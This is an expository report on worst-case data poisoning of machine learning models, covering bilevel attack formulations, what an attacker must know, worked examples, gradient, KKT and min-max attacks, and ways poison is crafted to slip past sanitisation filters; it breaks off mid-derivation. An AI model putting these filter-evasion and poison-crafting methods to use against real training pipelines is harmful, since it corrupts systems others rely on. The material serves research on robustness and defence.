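# Worst-case data poisoning attacks and what the attacker must know or see of the learner

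## What a worst-case poisoning attack is and what the attacker may know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training samples so that a machine learning model trained on them fails. In a worst-case poisoning attack, the attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the samples that do the most damage to a particular training algorithm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generates signatures of computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

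The damage from a poisoning attack depends on how much of the data the attacker controls, what the attacker knows about the training, and what the attacker can see of the model. An attacker may have some of this information without the rest. They may know every setting of the training algorithm but never see the data, have a copy of the data but not know the algorithm, or know neither but still observe how the model reacts.

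### Training, loss and test error

In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input x and a label y, such as an email and the word "spam", or a patient's measurements and a number for the progress of the disease. A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, often as the squared difference when labels are numerical. Training looks for parameters that make the total loss on the training data small. For neural networks, it starts from random parameters, and each step shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of samples.

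People care about a model's test error, its error on data it did not train on. Low training loss leads to low test error only if the training data resemble the data the model is later used on, and a poisoner deliberately makes the two differ.

The result the attacker faces depends on the search, the type of model, the loss, the settings (step size and number of passes over the data) and any filter that removes suspicious samples before training. In this report, "learner" means all of these together.

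### Adding samples and replacing them

An attacker can inject samples, adding n points to the clean data without changing it, or replace samples, swapping up to n clean points for others. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines its most general attack as replacement. For the same n, replacement is stronger because it also removes clean points that would have counteracted the poison. The poisoned share, η, is the fraction of the final training data that the attacker controls. It is n/(N+n) after injecting n points into N clean ones and n/N after replacing n of them.

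The attacker's power depends on the kind and size of the changes allowed, as well as on the share η. Some attackers can change only labels, some only inputs, and some can change both or invent samples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this division to sort the field. The size of each change may also be limited. An attack that alters every image in a dataset by an invisible amount has η = 100%, while one that inserts a few extreme outliers may have η below 1%, so comparing the two shares means little. Even when the attacker may insert anything, the inputs need some bounds (pixel values between 0 and 255, for example), or the worst case may not exist.

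### The attack as a bilevel problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the attacker's samples, Δ the set of samples the attacker may use, and V some clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. The worst-case injection attack is then

$$\max_{P \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^*(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, \theta).$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation whose objective depends on the result of another optimisation. The inner level, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ with the lowest training loss on the clean and poisoned data combined. The outer level, on the left, is the attacker's choice of P, scored by the trained model's loss L on clean data. The attacker can influence the parameters only by changing the training data.

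In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give two reasons this problem is hard to solve. The two levels conflict, since one lowers the loss and the other raises it on data from the same distribution. Also, every change to P changes the trained model, so in principle the attacker must retrain the model to score each candidate. Much of the technical work on poisoning tries to reduce this computation, for example by differentiating through the training or, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, by using heuristics instead of solving the exact problem.

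The inner level can be modelled in different ways, and an attack that is optimal for one version need not be optimal for another. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes that the defender trains on every permitted point. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports that most earlier formulations fix the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, during the attack, while one lets it readjust to the poisoned data. The formula above also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but neural network training usually stops short of it, at a point that depends on the starting parameters and the order of the samples. Sosnin and colleagues therefore write each training step into the problem, with the starting parameters and sample order fixed.

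### What the attacker wants

The outer level depends on the attacker's goal. In an accuracy-degrading attack (also called an indiscriminate or availability attack), the attacker wants high error on all test data, and the formula above applies unchanged. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen test input wrong and otherwise behave normally. The outer level then becomes a minimisation, in which the attacker looks for a P that gives the trained model low loss both on ordinary clean data and on the chosen input paired with the attacker's false label. A backdoor attack has the same form, except that the false label is paired with any input that contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. NIST notes that only backdoor attackers need control over test inputs as well as training data, because the trigger has to be inserted at test time.

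Routine performance checks usually reveal a general loss of accuracy, but they may miss a single wrong answer or a trigger that only the attacker knows about. What the attacker needs to know also depends on the goal. A targeted attacker must know the target input, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) assumes the attacker also knows that this input is in the test set. Cinà and colleagues found this assumption crucial to some published attacks, though earlier papers had not stated it. An attacker who optimises against one exact photograph has no guarantee of success on another photograph of the same object in different light.

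### Four kinds of information

Security researchers usually sort attackers into white-box (full knowledge), black-box (little or no knowledge beyond what they learn by querying the model) and gray-box (anything in between). These labels are too coarse for poisoning, because two gray-box attackers may know entirely different things. It helps to ask about four things separately.

One thing an attacker may know is the learning algorithm and its settings, including the filters. This is enough to write down the inner problem. Without it, the attacker has to guess, typically by training a surrogate, a stand-in model of a type that seems likely, and computing the poison against that. The damage the poisoned samples do to the real learner is called transfer.

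The attacker may also lack the training data. The poison competes with the clean samples for influence over the parameters, so the best poison depends on those samples. An attacker without them can collect surrogate data from a similar source. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish an attacker who has surrogate data but the right algorithm from one who has to substitute the algorithm too. They also doubt that a true zero-knowledge attacker exists, since anyone attacking an image classifier for animals knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

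The third thing the attacker may know is the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the samples. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data can produce different neural networks if their seeds differ. Studies that certify a training run tend to assume the attacker knows the seed, as Sosnin and colleagues do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for bounding the effect of poisoning on a given run, gives the attacker the starting parameters along with the architecture, data and settings.

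Feedback is different because it comes from the actual model under attack, during or after training. It may consist of the model's weights, its outputs on some queries, or just confirmation that an attempt worked. A fixed attack uses no feedback, and the attacker chooses all samples before training starts. In a closed-loop attack, the attacker looks at the model's current state or outputs before choosing the next samples. Closed-loop poisoning was rare in the literature that Cinà and colleagues surveyed, where most attackers without inside knowledge relied on surrogates and transfer.

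The four are not independent. An attacker who has the algorithm, all the data and the seed can rerun the training and compute every weight that feedback would reveal, so feedback only saves computation. Feedback becomes valuable when the attacker lacks one of the other three.

### Why researchers assume full knowledge

Most attackers will not know all this, as the researchers who assume it recognise. According to NIST, the main reason for the assumption is to test a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluate defences. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so the best attack with full knowledge does at least as much damage as the best attack with less. A defence that survives the best full-knowledge attack does not depend on keeping anything secret.

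Testing against weaker attackers has misled researchers before. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 that involved manipulated inputs to a finished model, not poisoned training data, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files past its nonlinear version. They suspected that nonlinearity gave protection, but the attack they had tried was suited to linear classifiers. After other researchers computed attacks for nonlinear classifiers, Šrndić and Laskov used that method and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

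Biggio and Roli say that full-knowledge attacks provide "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance, but these bounds depend on how well the attacker optimises. A known attack proves that at least that much damage is possible, and a more damaging one may exist. An objective that matches the attacker's goal less closely sometimes produces a stronger attack, because a smoother objective can be easier to optimise. Ruling out anything more damaging requires a proof, and exact proofs are currently available only for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested linear models on a few small datasets. On one with 100 training points, they could prove within an hour of computing that they had found the worst possible set of flipped labels for up to five flips. For six or more, they had an attack and a certified limit on the damage, with a gap between them. Earlier certification methods, applied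 to the same problems, gave only the trivial guarantee that test accuracy would be at least 0%.

A full-knowledge result is an upper estimate of the damage under stated conditions, not a forecast. Cinà and colleagues, who work in this field, criticize it on this point. They write that such threat models are useful for stress tests, but that how well the attacks work against production systems is unknown, and that some papers give the attacker nearly the entire training set. A forecast would also need the chance that a real attacker gets the access and the information, which the experiments do not measure.

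### One poisoned point

A case small enough to work by hand shows how much the learner matters. Ten clean points all sit at x = 1, y = 1. The learner fits a line through the origin, y = wx, by least squares: it picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors, which is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the x². For the clean data that is 10/10, so w = 1. The attacker may add one point with x between 0 and 3 and y between −1 and 1, which makes η = 1/11, or about 9%. The fit becomes

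$$w = \frac{10 + xy}{10 + x^2}.$$

Test data look like the clean data, so the test loss is (1 − w)² and the attacker wants w as far from 1 as possible. The way to get there is to pull w down. Lowering y lowers the numerator, so y = −1, and with that choice w keeps falling as x grows from 0 to 3. The best point is (3, −1). It gives w = 7/19, about 0.37, and a test loss of about 0.40. A careless attacker who just adds an ordinary point with its label flipped, (1, −1), gets w = 9/11, about 0.82, and a test loss of 0.03. With the same budget, the computed point does twelve times the damage. (If the attacker could replace a clean point instead of adding one, (3, −1) would bring w down to 1/3.)

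Now suppose the learner discards every point with x above 2. The point (3, −1) never reaches the fit, and w stays at 1. An attacker who knows the rule picks (2, −1) instead and gets w = 8/14, about 0.57. That point is the best choice here, though it would have been a poor one against the unfiltered learner. Suppose instead that the learner has no filter but minimises the sum of absolute errors rather than squared ones. Moving w away from 1 by some amount d then adds 10d to the error on the clean points and removes at most 3d from the error on the poisoned one, so no single point the attacker is allowed to add moves w at all. The best sample depends on the algorithm as much as on the data, and an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm cannot tell whether (3, −1) is highly damaging or harmless.

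The seed doesn't affect these fits, because least squares has one exact answer here. It does matter if the learner goes through the points once, one at a time, in an order set by the seed. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learner adds 0.1·x·(y − wx) to it after each point. On the ten clean points alone, w ends at 0.65. If (3, −1) comes first, the ten clean points that follow undo most of its effect and w ends at 0.55. If it comes last, w ends at −0.23. An attacker who knows the order and can choose a position in it will therefore want the poisoned point to come last.

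Suppose again that the learner uses exact least squares with the filter, and that the attacker suspects a limit on x but does not know where it lies. The attacker can see w after each retraining, and the learner always retrains from scratch on the ten clean points and one new poisoned point. The attacker can then find the limit by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, using y = −1 for every poisoned point.

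| Retraining | x tried | w observed | Where the limit must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.00 (discarded) | 1.5 to 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.60 | 1.875 to 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | 1.00 (discarded) | 1.875 to 2.0625 |
| 5 | 1.96875 | 0.58 | 1.96875 to 2.0625 |

By the third retraining the attacker is at 0.60, close to the 0.57 that full knowledge of the rule would have given. The attacker does not need to know the exact value of w, only whether it moved. Feedback has replaced knowledge of the filter, but the attacker needed five retrainings, two of which did no damage, while the informed attacker needed one. The number of attempts needed rises quickly if the filter has many limits instead of one. The attacker may not get those attempts if the learner trains only once or someone looks into why odd points keep arriving.

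## Attacks computed for linear models

In the one-point example, the attacker could find the worst point from an explicit formula for the fitted slope. A spam filter may have thousands of weights, one for each word, and there is usually no explicit formula for them. Retraining the filter on every candidate email would take far too long. In the early 2010s, researchers found a way around this for linear models, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Training a linear model with the usual losses is a convex problem, so the training loss, plotted against the parameters, is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where the search could get stuck. The slope of the loss is zero at the bottom of the bowl, and the attacker can use this fact to work out how the trained model will respond to a small change in the data.

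### How the model responds when a point moves

Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss on a single sample and (x̃, ỹ) the poisoned sample. At the minimum, the gradients of all the losses add up to zero:

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) = 0.$$

This is the optimality condition, and the attacker puts it in place of the inner training problem. When x̃ shifts slightly, the retrained parameters must shift too, by exactly the amount that keeps the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to x̃ gives that amount:

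$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tilde{x}} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, \tilde{y})}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde{x}}.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The other factor is a mixed derivative, which measures how much the point's pull on the parameters changes as the point moves. The same change in pull moves the model a long way where the bowl is shallow and hardly at all where it is steep. Mathematicians call this technique implicit differentiation. Multiplying by g, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters, gives the metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's test loss with respect to the poisoned sample:

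$$\frac{dL}{d\tilde{x}} = -g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, \tilde{y})}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde{x}}.$$

The one-point example has a single parameter, so the matrices are single numbers. Each sample's loss is half the squared error (the half doesn't affect the fit), and the search starts from the careless attacker's point, (1, −1), where w = 9/11. The Hessian is the sum of all the x², or 11. The gradient of the poisoned point's loss is x(wx − y), so the mixed derivative is 2wx − y, or 2.636. Dividing the mixed derivative by the Hessian and changing the sign gives dw/dx = −0.24. Refitting at x = 1.01 confirms this, since w falls from 0.8182 to 0.8158, or by 0.0024 for a step of 0.01. The test loss (1 − w)² has a slope of −0.364 in w at this point, so the metagradient is about +0.087 and the attacker should move the point to the right. Repeating the step leads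 to x = 3, the edge of the permitted range, which is the true worst case.

Gradient steps don't always find the most damaging point, even when convexity guarantees that the learner's own search succeeds. In classification a label cannot change gradually, so the attacker fixes it beforehand and moves only the input. Suppose the attacker in the example had fixed y at 1 instead of −1. Starting from x = 1.1, the steps again lead to x = 3, but the test loss there is only 0.10, compared with 0.40 for (3, −1). Starting from x = 0.9, they lead to about x = 0.49, where the test loss is 0.0006.

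The formula also shows what the attacker has to know. The Hessian depends on the clean training data, the loss function and the strength of any regularisation. The mixed derivative depends on the loss and on the current parameters, which the attacker gets by training on the same data. The attacker computes the gradient g from clean data used to measure the damage. The step size, the number of passes and the random seed do not appear, because the training loss has a single minimum and the solution is the same however the learner reaches it. The filter doesn't appear either, but it limits which values of x̃ the attacker can use.

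### The first gradient attacks

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to the support vector machine (SVM), one of the standard classifiers of the time. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that has a margin on either side. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) with labels y of +1 and −1, is zero for points on the correct side and beyond the margin, and those points have no influence on the boundary. The remaining points, called support vectors, determine the boundary completely.

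The attacker starts by copying a clean point and flipping the copy's label. The attacker then retrains the SVM with that point included, computes the metagradient on a validation set, moves the point a small step along it, and repeats until the gain becomes negligible. The steps must be small because the metagradient is valid only while no training point gains or loses influence on the boundary. If the poisoned point drifts beyond the margin, it no longer affects the boundary and the attack stalls. The method also works for SVMs with curved boundaries. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Biggio and colleagues retrained the SVM for every position of the poisoned point in a box and confirmed that the gradient steps ended at a good local maximum.

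Biggio and colleagues then tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with only 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one computed image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the flipped label, so the increase came from changing the pixels. The changes made the images look more like the class they were labelled as. For example, the foot of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1. It is unclear how large the effect would be with a larger training set, since the added image made up about 1% of the data and the results varied a lot between random draws. They also gave their attacker the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate set instead.

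Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to a broad family of learners with a convex objective, including those with constraints on the parameters. With constraints, the zero-gradient condition becomes a set of equations and inequalities, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and the attacker differentiates through those. Their attacker also has a different goal, which is to bring the learner close to a chosen target model with the smallest change to the data. On 1,600 wines, the aim was a classifier that judged quality by alcohol content alone. The computed changes achieved this with a total effort of 370 on Mei and Zhu's scale, against 515 for a simple rule that moved each point just far enough to fit the target model. On 4,601 emails, the computed changes made a spam filter ignore the word "credit"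 at an effort of 232, against 390 for deleting the word everywhere. The attacker could alter every sample in both cases, so the experiments measure how much effort it takes to steer a model, but they don't show what an attacker could do by poisoning only a small share of the data.

The simplest case uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the counts. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads them over the whole century. With a slope of exactly −0.1, it subtracts 5 days from the count for 1900 and adds 5 to the count for 2000, and the change rises evenly in the years between. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one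 end of the series by about 170 days. Both attacks flatten the line, but anyone who plotted the data would notice the second.

### Cheaper ways to solve the attacker's problem

Inverting the Hessian exactly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford used influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model changes when one sample changes. They evaluated the derivative given above with less computation by using an iterative solver, which multiplies the Hessian by one vector at a time and never has to store or invert the whole matrix. For SVMs, the attacker also has to replace the hinge loss with a slightly smoothed version, because the hinge loss consists of straight pieces and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

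Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, reduced the work further with a theorem about SVMs and logistic regression with two classes. If the permitted inputs for each class form a convex region, an attacker who can produce a model with n poisoned points can produce the same model with at most n points placed at two locations, one for each class (ignoring rounding to whole copies). The attacker therefore optimises two positions instead of hundreds.

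The min-max attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had published in 2017, avoids the Hessian altogether by replacing the test loss in the attacker's objective with the training loss. With enough data and a suitably regularised model, the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data. No loss is negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points can only make the total larger. The total training loss is therefore an approximate upper bound on what the attacker wants to raise, and the attacker can maximise that instead. Both sides now work on the same function in opposite directions. For convex losses the order of the two steps doesn't matter, which turns the problem (with regularisation left out) into

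$$\min_\theta \Big[ L(D, \theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\Delta} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big],$$

where L(D, θ) is the average loss on the clean data, ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, and Δ is the set of permitted samples. The attacker starts with some parameters, finds the permitted point with the highest loss, takes one training step on the clean data and that point, and repeats. The points found along the way become the poison.

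An attacker can reach a high total on this objective without damaging the model, because the learner may fit the clean data and ignore the poisoned points, much as the learner that minimised absolute errors did in the one-point example. The substitution also requires test data from the same distribution as the training data, so the min-max attack works for degrading accuracy but not for targeted attacks.

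### Choosing the model first

Koh and colleagues dealt with the wasted points by choosing a target model for the learner, whose parameters they call decoy parameters, before choosing any poison. A good decoy has a high test error. It also needs a fairly low loss on the clean training data, because otherwise the learner would find a model that fits better. To get candidates, they took test points that the clean model fitted badly, flipped their labels, added copies of them to the clean training data and trained on the mixture.

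Setting θ to the decoy leaves the poisoned points as the only unknowns in the optimality condition. Their gradients, computed at the decoy, must cancel the gradient of the clean data. Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack. Unlike Mei and Zhu's method, it doesn't require differentiating through the training.

In the one-point example, the ten clean points have a total gradient of −5 at a decoy of w = 0.5, so the poisoned point must supply x(0.5x − y) = 5. With y = −1, this gives x = 2.32. A decoy of w = 0.3 would require a gradient of 7, but a permitted point can supply at most 5.7, at (3, −1). Using that point anyway brings w to 0.37, which is lower than the attainable decoy of 0.5. Koh and colleagues also found in their experiments that aiming for an extreme decoy and missing it could do more damage than reaching a less extreme one.

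The decoy also fixes the min-max attack. The attacker still picks points that the current model fits badly, but only from those with a low loss under the decoy, so the learner can lower its loss by moving towards the decoy.

These attacks come without a guarantee that the learner ends up near the chosen model. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, supplied one. Their attacker trains on the clean data plus the poison so far, finds the sample on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, adds that sample and starts again. The attacker doesn't have to fix the number of points in advance. Define the distance to the target as that largest excess of loss over all possible samples. After T poisoned points the distance is at most

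$$\frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_p; D) - L(\theta_c; D)}{\gamma\, T},$$

where θ_p is the target, θ_c is the model trained on clean data, L here is the summed loss on the clean data D and γ is a constant that depends on the task and the target. The term α(T) is the regret, which is the extra loss from choosing parameters one step at a time instead of with hindsight. For suitably regularised convex losses it grows only as fast as the logarithm of T, so the distance goes to zero. The numerator also shows that a target with a low loss on the clean data takes fewer points to reach, which is why Koh and colleagues looked for decoys of that kind.

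Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of points. Consider any rival model that fits the clean data better than the target does. The poison has to make up for that advantage, and each poisoned point can contribute only so much. Without regularisation, the number of points is therefore at least

$$\sup_\theta \frac{L(\theta_p; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\sup_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)\big]}.$$

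Suppose the attacker in the one-point example wants to bring w down to 0. The clean loss is 0.0995 lower at w = 0.01 than at w = 0, and each permitted point can offset at most 0.0305 of that difference. The ratio is 3.27, so the attacker needs at least four points. Four points placed at (2.5, −1) bring w to exactly 0.

In experiments, the gap between the number of points the attack used and the lower bound varied. On Adult, a census dataset that Suya and colleagues reduced to 15,682 training records, the attacker wanted an SVM to misclassify one cluster of low-income people as high-income. The attack used 1,866 points and the bound was 1,667, so the attack could not be improved much. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, the attack needed 1,737 points to approach a model with about 6% test error, roughly twice the bound of 874. For a target with about 17% error, the bound was 4,904 and the attack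 added 6,192 points to 13,007 clean ones, making 32% of the training data poisoned. The bound applies only to the particular model the attack produced. Another model with the same error might take fewer points to reach, so the bound doesn't limit the damage from a given number of points.

The new method reduced the overall accuracy of SVMs about as much as the KKT attack did, and it was much more effective against logistic regression. In one cluster of the Adult dataset, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy to 0.5%, compared with 95.8% after the KKT attack with the same number of points. The KKT equation is easy to solve for the hinge loss, but for the logistic loss it becomes a hard non-convex problem. Suya and colleagues tested learners that did not filter their training data.

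### Building the filters into the attack

Koh and colleagues tested their attacks separately against five filters, each set to remove the most anomalous 5% of every class. Two filters measure a point's distance from the centre of its class, one in a straight line and the other only along the direction joining the two class centres. The other three measure the distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbour, its loss under a model trained on all the data, and its distance from a lower-dimensional space that contains most of the data.

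The class centres hardly move when an attacker adds 3% poison, so the attacker can calculate in advance which region will pass those two filters and keep the poison inside it. After each gradient step, the influence attack moves the point back to the nearest permitted position. The attacker in the one-point example likewise stopped at x = 2 when the learner discarded everything beyond it.

The attacker can evade the nearest-neighbour filter by putting many copies of a poisoned point in almost the same place, so that every copy has close neighbours. This doesn't weaken the attack, given the theorem that two locations are enough, and adding a little random noise prevents the learner from just deleting duplicates. To evade the loss filter, the attacker chooses poisoned points that each have a low loss under the decoy. If the attack works, the learned model ends up near the decoy, so the poisoned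 points have a low loss under that model too.

Koh and colleagues tried this on the Enron spam data, with 4,137 training emails, each described by 5,116 word counts. An SVM trained on the clean emails had a test error of 2.9%. The attacker knew the data, the learner and the test set, and added about 124 poisoned emails, equal to 3% of the clean training set. The table shows the lowest error across the five filters, which is the error if the learner happens to use the best one.

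| Attack | Test error with 3% poison | Computing time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one run on a graphics processor. It caused more error, 21%, when the attacker recalculated the class centres after each round to account for the small shift caused by the poison. Much of the damage comes from the steps taken to evade the filters. A basic gradient attack that respected only the class-centre limits never caused more than 10% error, and the loss filter limited the original min-max attack to 10.0%.

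The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of attack. On IMDB film reviews, the KKT and min-max attacks raised the error from 11.9% to 27.8% and 29.2% respectively. The influence attack, which was too slow to run on IMDB, raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish and had no appreciable effect on MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already shown in 2017 that no attack of this size could do much damage on those two image sets if the learner used both class-centre filters. They suspected that the number of features and the separation between the classes explain the differences between datasets.

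### Whether a cheap heuristic does as well

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, questioned whether poisoning linear classifiers requires bilevel optimization. Biggio had co-written the 2012 attack that the paper argues against. Their heuristic finds where samples of one class are densest and puts poisoned points there with the other class's label. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the training set or the model, and never has to retrain a model. To save more time, the attacker builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of real ones, so an MNIST image has 15 weights to adjust instead of 784 pixels.

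The tests used 400 MNIST images for training and added up to 100 poisoned ones, or 20% of the total. The heuristic did about as much damage as the gradient attacks and sometimes more. It took about 11 seconds to produce 100 poisoned images, while the gradient attacks took 123 seconds for an SVM and 261 seconds for logistic regression on the same pair of digits. For logistic regression on small colour photographs of frogs and ships, the heuristic took 9 seconds and the gradient attack took 4.7 hours.

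For an attacker who controls a fifth of the data and faces no filter, knowing the exact learner seems to add little on these tasks. The tie may only mean that gradient ascent stopped at a poor local maximum, as it did in the one-point example with the label fixed at 1, so it doesn't show that the worst case is mild. Cinà and colleagues compared their heuristic with the older gradient attacks but not with the KKT attack, which reached 17% error on Enron in under half a minute. Their timings show an advantage over slow optimisation methods, but faster ones already existed.

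The heuristic's advantage is also doubtful when the attacker has a small budget and faces a filter. Under those conditions, Koh and colleagues found that a fast attack that adds mislabelled test points was far less effective than their own. In the one-point example, the densest place is x = 1, so the heuristic would choose (1, −1). That point does one-twelfth as much damage as the computed point, (3, −1), which gains its influence by lying far out. Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit how far out a point can lie, which may be why the heuristic did so well on images.

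### Regularisation as a defence

A penalty on large parameters limits how much any one sample can change the model, but the poisoned model can still end up with a higher test loss. The penalty adds to the Hessian in the formula for dθ/dx̃, and a larger Hessian means a smaller response. In the one-point example, adding 2.5w² to the training loss raises the Hessian from 11 to 16 and weakens dw/dx at (1, −1) from −0.24 to −0.13. But the penalty also pulls w towards 0 by itself, which lowers the clean fit to 0.67. The worst poisoned point then brings w down to 0.29, for a test loss of 0.50, compared with 0.40 without the penalty.

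Koh and colleagues observed something similar on Enron. They computed the poison for a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09, then varied the learner's actual strength from 0.009 to 0.9. When the learner filtered by distance from the class centre, test error generally rose with λ. Their explanation is that a strongly regularised model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean ones worse. At λ = 0.009 the influence attack produced less than 10% error, though the min-max attack still produced 22%. When the learner filtered by loss instead, stronger regularisation could help, because it changed the model enough for the filter to detect some of the poison.

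Cinà and colleagues report the opposite, that their classifiers became less robust as regularisation got weaker. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the smoother functions that strong regularisation produces. The two findings may come from different ranges of regularisation strength. Cinà and colleagues used values of 1 and 100 for a constant C, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. With 400 training images and the usual definition of C, those correspond to a λ of about 0.0025 and 0.000025, both weaker than anything in the Enron test. A model with almost no penalty may fit the poison, while one with a heavy penalty may fail to fit the clean data. That would reconcile the results, but the datasets, filters and poisoned shares also differ, and neither paper covers a wide enough range to settle it. Finding the best λ is also harder in practice because the data available for choosing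 it contain the poison too.

### Poison that is hard to detect in regression

As with the falsified ice records of Lake Mendota, a few large changes to the training data are enough to attack linear regression, but they are easy to spot. One method from 2018 draws random points, rounds their inputs to the edge of the permitted range and gives them labels from the opposite extreme, so a filter for extreme values catches them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* adds a term for the risk of detection to the attacker's objective, and the attacker chooses its weight. A higher weight makes each point less damaging, so the attacker needs more of them. The paper argues that attackers can often add enough points in industry, where training data may come from thousands of identical sensors with the same vulnerability.

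The attacker in this work knows the data and the type of model but not the filter, and computes the poison against a learner without one. The paper reports that the poison still evaded existing defences, and that some of these left the model worse than no defence would have. Many of the defences also need to know what share of the data is poisoned, which a real learner would have to guess. The paper's own defence, BayesClean, does not need this number. It fits a regression model that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses that estimate to decide which points to reject. According to the paper, it improves on earlier defences when the poison is hard to detect and makes up a substantial part of the data. Koh and colleagues had given their attacker the exact rules of every filter. If the regression results are right, an attacker who can add more points may not need to know those rules.

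## Attacks on neural networks with poison fixed before training

The attacks on linear models work because training always ends at the same minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the starting parameters and the order of the samples determine which one a training run approaches. The attacks in this section aim to lower accuracy on all test data. The attacker knows the network, its training settings and the clean training data, and chooses every poison sample before training starts.

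### Why the formulas for linear models lose their guarantees

Suppose the learner in the one-point example is a two-layer network that predicts y = abx, with parameters a and b, instead of y = wx. The ten clean points at x = 1, y = 1 have zero loss whenever ab = 1, so (a, b) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) are all equally good. These solutions form curves along which the loss is flat, so the Hessian has no inverse there and the formula for dθ/dx̃ is undefined.

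The gradient is also zero at a = b = 0, where the network predicts 0 for every input. Training would not normally end there, because after almost any small change to the parameters, it would move them towards a better fit. A zero gradient therefore doesn't prove that the learner has reached the minimum, although it would if the loss were bowl-shaped.

All the minima of this tiny network make the same predictions, but in a large network two sets of parameters can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on test data. An attacker may therefore compute the response of one minimum while the learner retrains to another. The learner also usually stops before it reaches any minimum. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can still apply implicit differentiation to large networks, but that the result is no longer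 guaranteed to be correct. They have to assume that the Hessian has an inverse and then approximate that inverse, usually losing some accuracy.

The less computationally demanding attacks on linear models also work poorly against neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried the min-max attack on two networks trained on MNIST, and the accuracy of both rose slightly. The attack maximises the training loss, but a flexible network can probably fit the poisoned points and still fit the clean ones. Decoy models built from flipped labels also help little. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

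### Back-gradient: differentiating through a short training run

In 2017 Luis Muñoz-González, Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed an attack that doesn't need the minimum. Training is a sequence of steps, and each step is a formula that the attacker can differentiate. If the learner uses plain gradient descent with step size s, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t, \tilde{x}).$$

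The poisoned sample x̃ affects the new parameters directly, through the gradient, and indirectly, through its effect on all earlier steps. Differentiating gives

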